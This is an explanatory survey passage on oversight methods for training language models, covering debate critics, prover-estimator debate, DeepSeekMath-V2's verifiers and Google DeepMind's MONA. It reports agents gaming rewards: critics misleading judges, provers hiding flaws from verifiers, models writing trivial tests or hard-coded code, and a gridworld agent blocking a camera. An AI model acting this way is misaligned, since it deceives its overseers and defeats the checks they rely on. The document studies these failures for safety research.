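| Judge's verdicts | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Got worse |

With the Llama judge, both debates made the solver more accurate than training against the judge alone, though less accurate than training with true answers. But in the longer debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the solver in its first turn, then attacked the solution in its last, when the solver could no longer answer. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger Qwen judge.

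The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from differences between its rewards. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that harsh critiques lower the acceptance rate from 80% to 20% for right answers and from 50% to 5% for wrong ones. The judge rejects most right answers, but they still earn 0.15 more on average than wrong ones. If the critic wins every debate, that difference disappears and the solver has only noise to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the early Google DeepMind runs, and it suggests accuracy might eventually have stalled or fallen in the runs by Wells and colleagues too.

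An unrestrained critic behaved similarly in both experiments. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference protected the judge, though the evidence suggests it was the word limits. Kenton and colleagues also argue that the MATH problems were too easy for the Qwen model, which could already solve and judge most of them. Wells and colleagues describe their results as signs of life, and say they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the comparison without a critic. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. It is unknown whether such changes would be enough or would only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

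### Does the critic need training?

If a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid teaching a model to mislead judges. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by choosing the solver's most successful answer out of as many as 20. Without a critic, choosing from more answers made the chosen answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Also selecting the best critiques added only small, statistically insignificant gains.

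Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion and consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver. In their early tests, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Gould and colleagues used only ten programming problems, and choosing among 20 answers puts much less pressure on a judge than thousands of training updates. A solver in training can also learn to get past a fixed critic, just as it can with a fixed judge. Still, neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

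Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That ability isn't enough by itself, because the critic must also learn to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when trained on the true verdicts, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or that arguments too rarely changed them. The summary critics that Saunders and colleagues trained in 2022 had a related problem in that they could detect flaws that their written critiques left out.

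### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In longer debates, the players can divide an argument until only one small claim is left for the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version is different. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

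This works only if the critic can find the faulty part. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that people who debated physics problems could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose error an equally expert opponent couldn't find. They called these obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent knows that something is wrong but can only guess where.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that the claim is false, but neither debater can find the factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has to pick a range to challenge, and the dishonest one splits that range into ten more. If only one range in ten contains a factor each time, the honest debater has a one in a million chance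 of picking it six times in a row, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true claim.

The judge can't distrust all long arguments, because many correct ones are long, and a dishonest critic can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Iterated amplification has the same weakness. If the team splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, the result may look sound unless someone checks every part.

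### Betting on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the second player has to do. The first player, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one. It only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can check. In the last round the prover receives

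a × (t − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, t is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not, and a is 1 for a bet that p is too low, −1 for a bet that it is too high, and 0 for no bet. The estimator receives the opposite amount.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it gains nothing on average. The opposite bet also gains nothing on average. The estimator can also state that exactly one subclaim is false, so its estimates are consistent with rejecting the original claim. In earlier rounds, the prover bets on whether an estimate agrees with the estimator's own probabilities for the next layer of subclaims.

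An honest prover with a correct argument can still win, assuming that it can answer every subclaim in the argument and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results, a quarter of those results would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a ten-step proof where every step must hold, one error is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

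With d layers of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three layers this is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. When ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, as is often the case in mathematical proofs, the method offers no guaranteed saving over checking the whole argument. A July 2026 revision introduced the current definition of stability and corrected an error in the main theorem.

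The estimator needs neither assumption to defeat a dishonest prover, so the method errs towards rejecting good arguments. But the estimator needs enough computation, and the bound on that computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theory also assumes that the person judges the final claims correctly and that training finds the strategies it describes.

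Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a prover and estimator, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. In the main run, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them about a 50% chance. The models never learned to play the game well enough to test whether it exposes obfuscated arguments, so Guan and Hou don't regard the result as a refutation of the theory.

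## Retraining the overseer as the agent improves: DeepSeekMath-V2

Debate training adds a critic but leaves the judge unchanged. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also retrains the judge. A prover writes mathematical proofs, and the judge, called a verifier, looks for errors in them and supplies the reward. As the prover improves, the verifier trains on its new proofs. By the end, the labels for that training come from the verifier's own repeated checking.

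Most reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a correct final answer. But a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and some tasks, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, have no numerical answer to check. Models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and declared them valid. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so the reward has to come from something that can evaluate prose.

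### Teaching a verifier to find errors

The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no model solution to compare against. It lists the errors it finds and predicts a score s′. If the experts gave the proof s, the verifier's reward is

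1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its output is in the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on which errors the verifier lists. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a number that might be zero. A verifier that scores it 0 because of an imaginary mistake elsewhere still earns the full reward. A prover that tried to fix the imaginary mistake would still have an invalid proof.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *ProofVerifier* when they trained verifiers on the verdict alone. A verifier that guesses "correct" or "incorrect" at random is right half the time, so even looping or garbled analyses earned rewards. Once such text appeared, training often collapsed within five to ten updates. The team had another language model withhold the reward from garbled analyses, but that model didn't check the mathematics.

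DeepSeek's remedy does check it. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the errors were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings. The verifier's reward then became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × q

where q is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. The right score with invented errors now earns 1 × 0 = 0.

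The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise that rating, so some of the rise could be overoptimisation. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a better-grounded version, in which the meta-verifier rates each analysis by how well it agrees with the experts' assessment of the proof.

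### Paying the prover to admit its errors

The prover trains to earn high scores from the verifier. When DeepSeek asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found a flaw. The team therefore made self-assessment part of the task. After each proof, the prover writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives itself a score s′. Its reward is

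0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, and q is its rating of the self-assessment. (After its own training, the verifier also does the meta-verifying.) The results in the table hold if q is 1 whenever it affects them.

| The proof | Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Small errors, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
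| Small errors, claimed as perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, claimed as perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses, admitted | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses, claimed as perfect | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A prover that can't find a sound proof earns 0.24 instead of nothing if it admits this. The weights also avoid the problem in the copied-picture example, where a large bonus made it worthwhile to copy and confess, because a sound proof always earns more than a flawed proof whose flaw the prover admits and the verifier also finds.

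In the last two rows, though, honesty lowers the prover's reward by 0.24. The formula compares the prover's assessment with the verifier's, which may be wrong. If the verifier catches a fatal flaw with probability p, claiming a perfect proof earns 1 − p on average, and admitting the flaw earns 0.24p + 0.76(1 − p). Admitting the flaw therefore earns more only if p is above one half. DeepSeek's prompt warns the prover that cheating will be noticed and penalised, but this is true only when the verifier finds the flaw.

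So the second term mainly teaches the prover to predict its overseer, which is useful because a prover that can anticipate objections can fix its proof before submitting it. But informed oversight is about flaws that the agent knows of and the overseer doesn't, and this reward encourages the prover not to mention them. The verifier might well recognise such a flaw once the prover had pointed it out, but the formula would still multiply a good rating for the self-assessment by zero. Rescoring the proof after reading the self-assessment might make some use of the admission, but it would also lower the reward for admitting the flaw.

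In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA later reused DeepSeek's reward design but set the weight on self-assessment to 0 and the weight on the proof score to 1. Their system still reached gold-medal level at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), using separate verification passes to find errors.

### Labelling new proofs by repeated checking

A better prover makes subtler mistakes, which take experts longer to find. DeepSeek first sped up the work by showing its experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Checking an error that someone has already named is easier than finding it, and the team realised that the meta-verification skill could take over this step too. The automatic procedure works as follows:

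1. The verifier analyses the proof n times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports errors, the model makes m separate checks of whether the errors are real. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of the checks agree with it.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are confirmed, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis produces a confirmed error, the label is 1. The remaining proofs are thrown out or sent to an expert.

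A flaw reported in only a few analyses can still determine the label if the checks confirm it, whereas a majority vote would discard it. The next table uses made-up settings of n = 16 and k = 2 and assumes that the checks are always right.

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Labelled as flawed | Set aside | Labelled as perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% | 37% | 44% |
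| 1% | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A verifier that catches a type of flaw only one time in five can thus produce mostly correct labels for it. Training on those labels teaches the next verifier to catch the flaw more often in a single pass. If training also raises its chance of spotting a rarer flaw from 1% to 5%, another round of labelling can find more examples of that flaw to train on.

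This is amplification and distillation, with a fixed procedure replacing the person who organised the copies in 2018. The n analyses and their checks form the slow, capable team, and the next verifier learns to give the team's score in one pass. The verifier learns by reinforcement, but the label is set before it answers, so it can't increase its reward by being persuasive. In this respect its training resembles imitation, whereas the prover is trained to get the verifier's approval.

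In each round, DeepSeek first trained the verifier, then trained the prover starting from that model. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined the skills of verifying and writing proofs. As in ALBA, an earlier model sets the reward for a later one.

People wrote the scoring rules, scored the first proofs and analyses, and reviewed the verifier's findings in the earlier rounds. In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. These rounds matter most for the scheme because they contain the hardest proofs and the least human input. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure.

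### Who graded the results

For the hardest competitions, DeepSeek also used the verifier after training. The system wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and rewrote the best ones using the analyses. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that this could cost about $3,000 per problem.

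| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Human experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part of a fifth | Human experts |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 118 out of 120 | Human experts |
| ProofBench Advanced (30 olympiad-style problems) | 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house school-competition problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
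| IMO 2024 shortlist | Proofs improved with repeated self-correction | Its own verifier |

The first four results are good evidence that the training produced real mathematical ability. The best human score on the same Putnam exam was 90. None of DeepSeekMath-V2's marks was official. Google DeepMind's Gemini system also solved five of the six IMO problems, but the olympiad confirmed its score of 35 out of 42 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

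The last two results are much weaker evidence. The prover was trained to satisfy this line of verifiers and its competitors were not, so the comparison favours DeepSeek even if the verifier is fairly accurate. Model graders can also score proofs of this kind too highly. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a grader built on another DeepSeek model gave DeepSeekMath-V2 an average of 73.8% on ProofBench Advanced, 12 points more than human experts gave it.

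Later systems have overtaken DeepSeekMath-V2. At the 2026 IMO, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored a perfect 42, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei's system did the same, also with official grading, according to Jurnalul.ro's *Premieră mondială* (2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI scored 42 in a test run by an investor, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), but Jurnalul.ro notes that AI agents graded that test. NVIDIA's system scored 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Dang and colleagues reached 87.6% on ProofBench Advanced with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to a model grader, at about $9 per problem.

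### Other ways to keep the reward up to date

DeepSeek's model generates the automatic labels used to train it to judge proofs. For Kimi K2, released in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used labels from outside the model, but they came from tasks other than the ones the model was meant to judge.

For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 writes several answers, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs. The critic uses rubrics, some designed specifically to prevent reward hacking, and its rankings determine the reward. K2 also trains on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where success can be checked with a program or a known answer. Moonshot AI keeps updating the critic during training, using K2's latest attempts at these tasks.

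The critic therefore learns from results that it cannot influence. This approach relies on better judgement on checkable tasks carrying over to tasks that can't be checked. Some faults probably affect both kinds of task. For example, if the critic favours confident but unsupported claims, seeing a confidently described program fail could help correct that. But a program's test results would never reveal a preference for sentimental endings in stories.

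Both companies were extending an older practice, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes. To keep a reward model reliable as the policy's answers improved, developers collected human comparisons of the newer answers, retrained the reward model, trained the policy again, and repeated the process.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much this helps. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a large reward model stood in for people and defined the true quality. In each of four rounds, the large model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model about a hundredth of its size learned from these comparisons, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the smaller model.

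In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive over the same range. The gap between the reward and true quality shrank with each round, though most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in everything the researchers tried.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. DeepSeek carries its models forward from round to round, so this result suggests that a retrained verifier may not undo what the prover learned from an earlier version. The result may not apply, however,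 because DeepSeek's models are much larger.

Wolf and colleagues also had an advantage that DeepSeek lacked. The same large model supplied the labels in every round, and those labels were correct by definition. To match this, DeepSeek's experts would have had to score every new batch of proofs. Wolf and colleagues' experiment therefore shows what retraining can do when the labels are right.

Retraining can also bring back old mistakes. *Reward Engine* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, tests a reward against counterexamples before using it. It accepts a repair only if the repaired reward still handles the cases collected so far, and then freezes the reward while it is in use.

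### Flaws that prover and verifier both miss

Retraining corrects the verifier only where a label disagrees with it. If no analysis finds the flaw in a bad proof, as in the last row of the labelling table, the proof gets a label of 1, the next verifier learns to accept it, and the prover receives the full reward for writing similar proofs. DeepSeek's prover starts each round as a copy of its verifier, so the two are likely to miss many of the same flaws.

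The danger is greatest on hard problems. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts at a problem, one is sound, two have a flaw the verifier can't detect, and 97 have flaws it can. Three attempts earn the full reward, and two of those are wrong. On an easy problem with 60 sound attempts and the same two flawed ones, only two of the 62 rewarded attempts would be wrong.

Dang and colleagues describe something similar, which they call the Cognitive Well, in systems that revise a proof until a grader accepts it. The grader is usually the same model as the solver, and each revision removes what the grader flagged, until only flaws it misses are left. One such system gave its own solutions full marks five times in a row on 28 of the 30 ProofBench Advanced problems, although most of those solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grader's instructions. In one case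 the grader passed a solution that included an explicit statement that it was incomplete.

No model in that system was being trained, so the solver found the loophole through revision alone. To address this, Dang and colleagues take the doubtful steps out of the proof and give each one to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem, while other copies try to prove the opposite. A copy that hasn't read the surrounding argument can't be swayed by it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method scored 55% on ProofBench Advanced, compared with 34.3% for a version that used a similar amount of computation on ordinary revision. It should help with errors caused by a persuasive context, but less with errors that every copy would make even without that context.

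Another option is to use different models as verifiers, and Moshkov and colleagues measured how much this helps. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each judged 300 difficult proofs eight times: the general release, one trained further by imitation, and one trained further by reinforcement learning. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs counted as correct.

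| Who judges, and how many must approve | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Imitation and reinforcement versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

On its own, the imitation version accepted eight wrong proofs, six of which the reinforcement version rejected. Even versions of the same model can therefore catch some of each other's errors. But the strictest panel also rejected four in five correct proofs. In a search this only causes delay, but in training it would withhold reward from many correct proofs.

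One of the wrong proofs that got through relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a simple counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three versions approved it in all eight of their judgements, so no voting rule could have rejected it without also rejecting correct proofs with the same unanimous approval.

The outside jury noticed that mistake, but it also makes mistakes. At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's verifiers and the jury both estimated that the submitted proofs deserved about 32 points, but the official graders gave them 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the models gave credit for arguments that the graders considered worth almost nothing. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share, even though the jury's members came from three other companies.

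Yang and colleagues kept people in the process for this reason. They accepted a label for a proof only if five judgements by three different models all agreed. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, the model that wrote the proof and how they had prompted it. People checked a small sample from each group, and the researchers discarded the whole group if too few labels matched human judgement. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 for labelling everything by hand. In the groups that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the sampled labels on average. But 12 of the 30 groups failed, even though the models had agreed on every proof in them.

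## Approval instead of outcomes: the MONA experiments

Critics, panels of judges and retrained verifiers are all ways of making the overseer's score more accurate. *MONA*, from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), assumes that some errors will remain and stops the policy from planning ahead to exploit them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the score for its current step, as in ALBA, and that score includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. Rohin Shah, a co-author, traces the idea to Christiano.

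The paper distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. In single-step hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user or an artist submits a copied picture. Multi-step hacking takes at least two actions, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent might disable an attack detector and later collect a reward because no attacks are detected.

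Multi-step hacking is usually harder to catch than single-step hacking. Early actions can corrupt the evidence the overseer uses to judge later ones, and a long series of actions can lead to situations no person has experienced. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacking even when the overseer can't detect it.

### Leaving out later rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action at step i to maximise the expected value of

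rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this sum with

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that starting a task properly gets 0.8 in approval now and leads to a reward of 1 later. Blocking a sensor looks a little odd and gets only 0.3 in approval, but leads to a reward of 2. With γ = 1, ordinary training favours blocking the sensor by 2.3 to 1.8, while MONA favours the proper start by 0.8 to 0.3. The overseer only has to rate blocking the sensor below the proper start, even if it doesn't recognise that blocking the sensor is part of a hack.

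In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that a trained agent can get its foresight from two sources. The overseer can reward actions that it expects to lead to good outcomes, or the training algorithm can discover which actions lead to later rewards. Those discoveries give reinforcement learning most of its power, but they can include plans that nobody understands, so MONA relies only on the overseer's foresight.

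The paper proves a theorem about the resulting incentives, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control anything that its action can affect and that can in turn affect the agent's objective. In ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by making later rewards easier to earn.

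Another theorem compares MONA with imitation. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would expect to earn by taking over after the current step, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, while a perfect imitator can only match the expert. This is because the MONA agent departs from what the expert would do only when another action scores higher. However, the theorem concerns measured reward, which may not be what people want.

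### Tests that are easy to pass

The main experiment represents a developer who can check a model's code only with tests that the model has written. Farquhar and colleagues used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has long since superseded. Each trial had two steps:

1. The model read a problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each test 1 if the input was valid and the output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The average was the main part of the reward, which counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.
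2. The model wrote code to solve the problem. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

The instructions for rating the tests had no criterion for how well the tests covered the problem. Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and measured true quality with ten to twenty separate tests per problem that didn't affect the rewards. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, they lowered its starting level by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

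At first the code contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps both agents had improved, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower than the MONA agent's. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a text containing only a space.

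By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated a test with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing a function that always returned a constant.

The ordinary agent ended with the higher measured reward, but the MONA agent scored higher on the separate tests. A developer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the agent that was worse at programming.

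The size of the rewards helps explain the result. A perfect rating for the tests was worth 0.1, no more than passing one extra test out of ten. An agent could earn that rating by repeating a correct but trivial test, so the ordinary agent gave up little or nothing by making its tests easy. The MONA agent got no extra reward for easy tests when it wrote them, because the benefit came a step later.

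AXRP host Daniel Filan questioned this explanation in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors. If trivial and thorough tests get the same rating, MONA gives the agent no reason to write thorough ones either, and trivial tests are the easiest to write. Lindner thought the model didn't start out inclined to write trivial tests, and that the rater probably favoured fuller ones without being instructed to. He considered this realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But the team never tried a rater that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much MONA's success depended on that preference.

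Both agents also sometimes wrote code with a separate case for each test, which returned the expected output without solving the problem. MONA does not discourage this because it takes only one step. The penalty for long code kept it from increasing the agents' reward.

In another two-step experiment, ordinary training led a model to base loan decisions on applicants' nationality, despite a penalty for mentioning it. With MONA, the model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

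### Blocking the camera

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated world based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the trial when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, then get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

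To set the approval, the researchers trained an expert that pushes in only one box and calculated how much reward it could expect from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't bring this expert any closer to finishing, so the agent gets no extra approval for blocking it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original team's released data on neural-network agents. The ordinarily trained agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of trials and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of trials.

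Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA worked only because the agent never came across the hack. They started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the right behaviour from scratch.

An overseer with perfect foresight is unrealistic, and developers who had such an expert could simply copy it, so the researchers added random errors to the approval. They also varied the number of steps over which the agent maximised reward before the approval took over, from 1 (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary training).

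With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour. Longer horizons led to hacking, first from the starting positions where blocking the camera led to reward soonest. With noisy approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task, while a somewhat longer horizon let it make up for the overseer's mistakes. Some horizons still produced good behaviour without hacking, a range Lindner described to AXRP as something like 5 to 15 steps. More noise raises the lower end of this range, because the agent needs to look further ahead to do the task well, but the hack still takes the same number of steps, so the range narrows.

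Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered, but he called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer that consistently favoured the first move of a hack would be more dangerous, and the experiment didn't include one.

A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward, either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two paths:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
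|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The agent takes the upper path if it looks one step ahead, the lower path if it looks two steps ahead, and the upper path again if it looks all three steps ahead. Similarly, an agent could make the first move of a hack because that move happens to score well, then need only a short horizon to complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but the possibility prevents them from proving that a given horizon rules out all longer hacks.

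### Forecasts and results

The overseer must base its approval on how good an action seems, without checking what the action later causes. If it waits for the result, a successful hack raises the approval for the step that set it up, so the approval reintroduces the later rewards that MONA leaves out.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to set the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
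|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | It may foresee a high reward without revealing that a hack will produce it |
| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
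| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The same as ordinary training |

The researchers tested a version of the fourth method in the loan experiment. A frozen model made the decision after the agent's first step, and the quality of that decision set the approval. The multi-step hack soon returned. The agent could no longer benefit from cooperating with its later self, but it learned to influence the frozen model instead. In ALBA, earlier models also set rewards, but they do so by judging the agent's action. Here the frozen model completed the task, so the agent could earn reward by manipulating it.

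A forecast can cause the same problem if it is accurate about the reward but not about how the agent will get it. On AXRP, Filan gave an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, correctly predicts that the book will sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda. The overseer would have had no reason to favour that opening if it had not foreseen the sales, and would have rejected it if it had also foreseen the propaganda.

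Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with a prediction market, where some traders may know that a plan will score well without anyone explaining why. He thought it less likely when a person imagines how a plan would unfold. He also conceded that nobody has a general method for designing approval that avoids the problem.

The overseer can safely look at some results. In a comment on the blog post, Shah suggested that the overseer of an agent using a computer should see the screen immediately after each action. The overseer could then notice that the agent had clicked the wrong link and approve of going back.

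### What the agent loses

MONA doesn't prevent hacking within a step, so developers have to choose steps small enough to judge. Lindner told AXRP that developers of a research agent, for example, could stop it after an hour and ask whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. He suggested using the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. A better overseer, perhaps an amplified one, could allow longer steps. The usual training of chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA because it scores one response at a time.

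Farquhar and colleagues also accept that a MONA agent won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, a drawback Christiano had raised in his discussion with Wei Dai. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such a move through ordinary training because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a plan that scores well but that the overseer can't understand could be either a good strategy or a way to exploit errors in the reward.

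Filan thought move 37 was a weak example, since strong players took it seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He can often recognise an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of, so he expected MONA to allow performance well above human level, though how far above has not yet been measured.

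*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, which sets out Google DeepMind's wider plans, prefers limiting an agent's horizon to methods such as quantilising, which make the agent optimise less strongly in general. It argues that weaker optimisation would hold back everything an agent does, whereas a limited horizon leaves short tasks unaffected. Lindner was less sure that MONA was better than quantilising and wanted experiments to compare them.

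MONA removes a training incentive for multi-step hacking, but an agent that has acquired its own goals may still plan such hacks. It might use a single step to commit itself to a plan for later steps.

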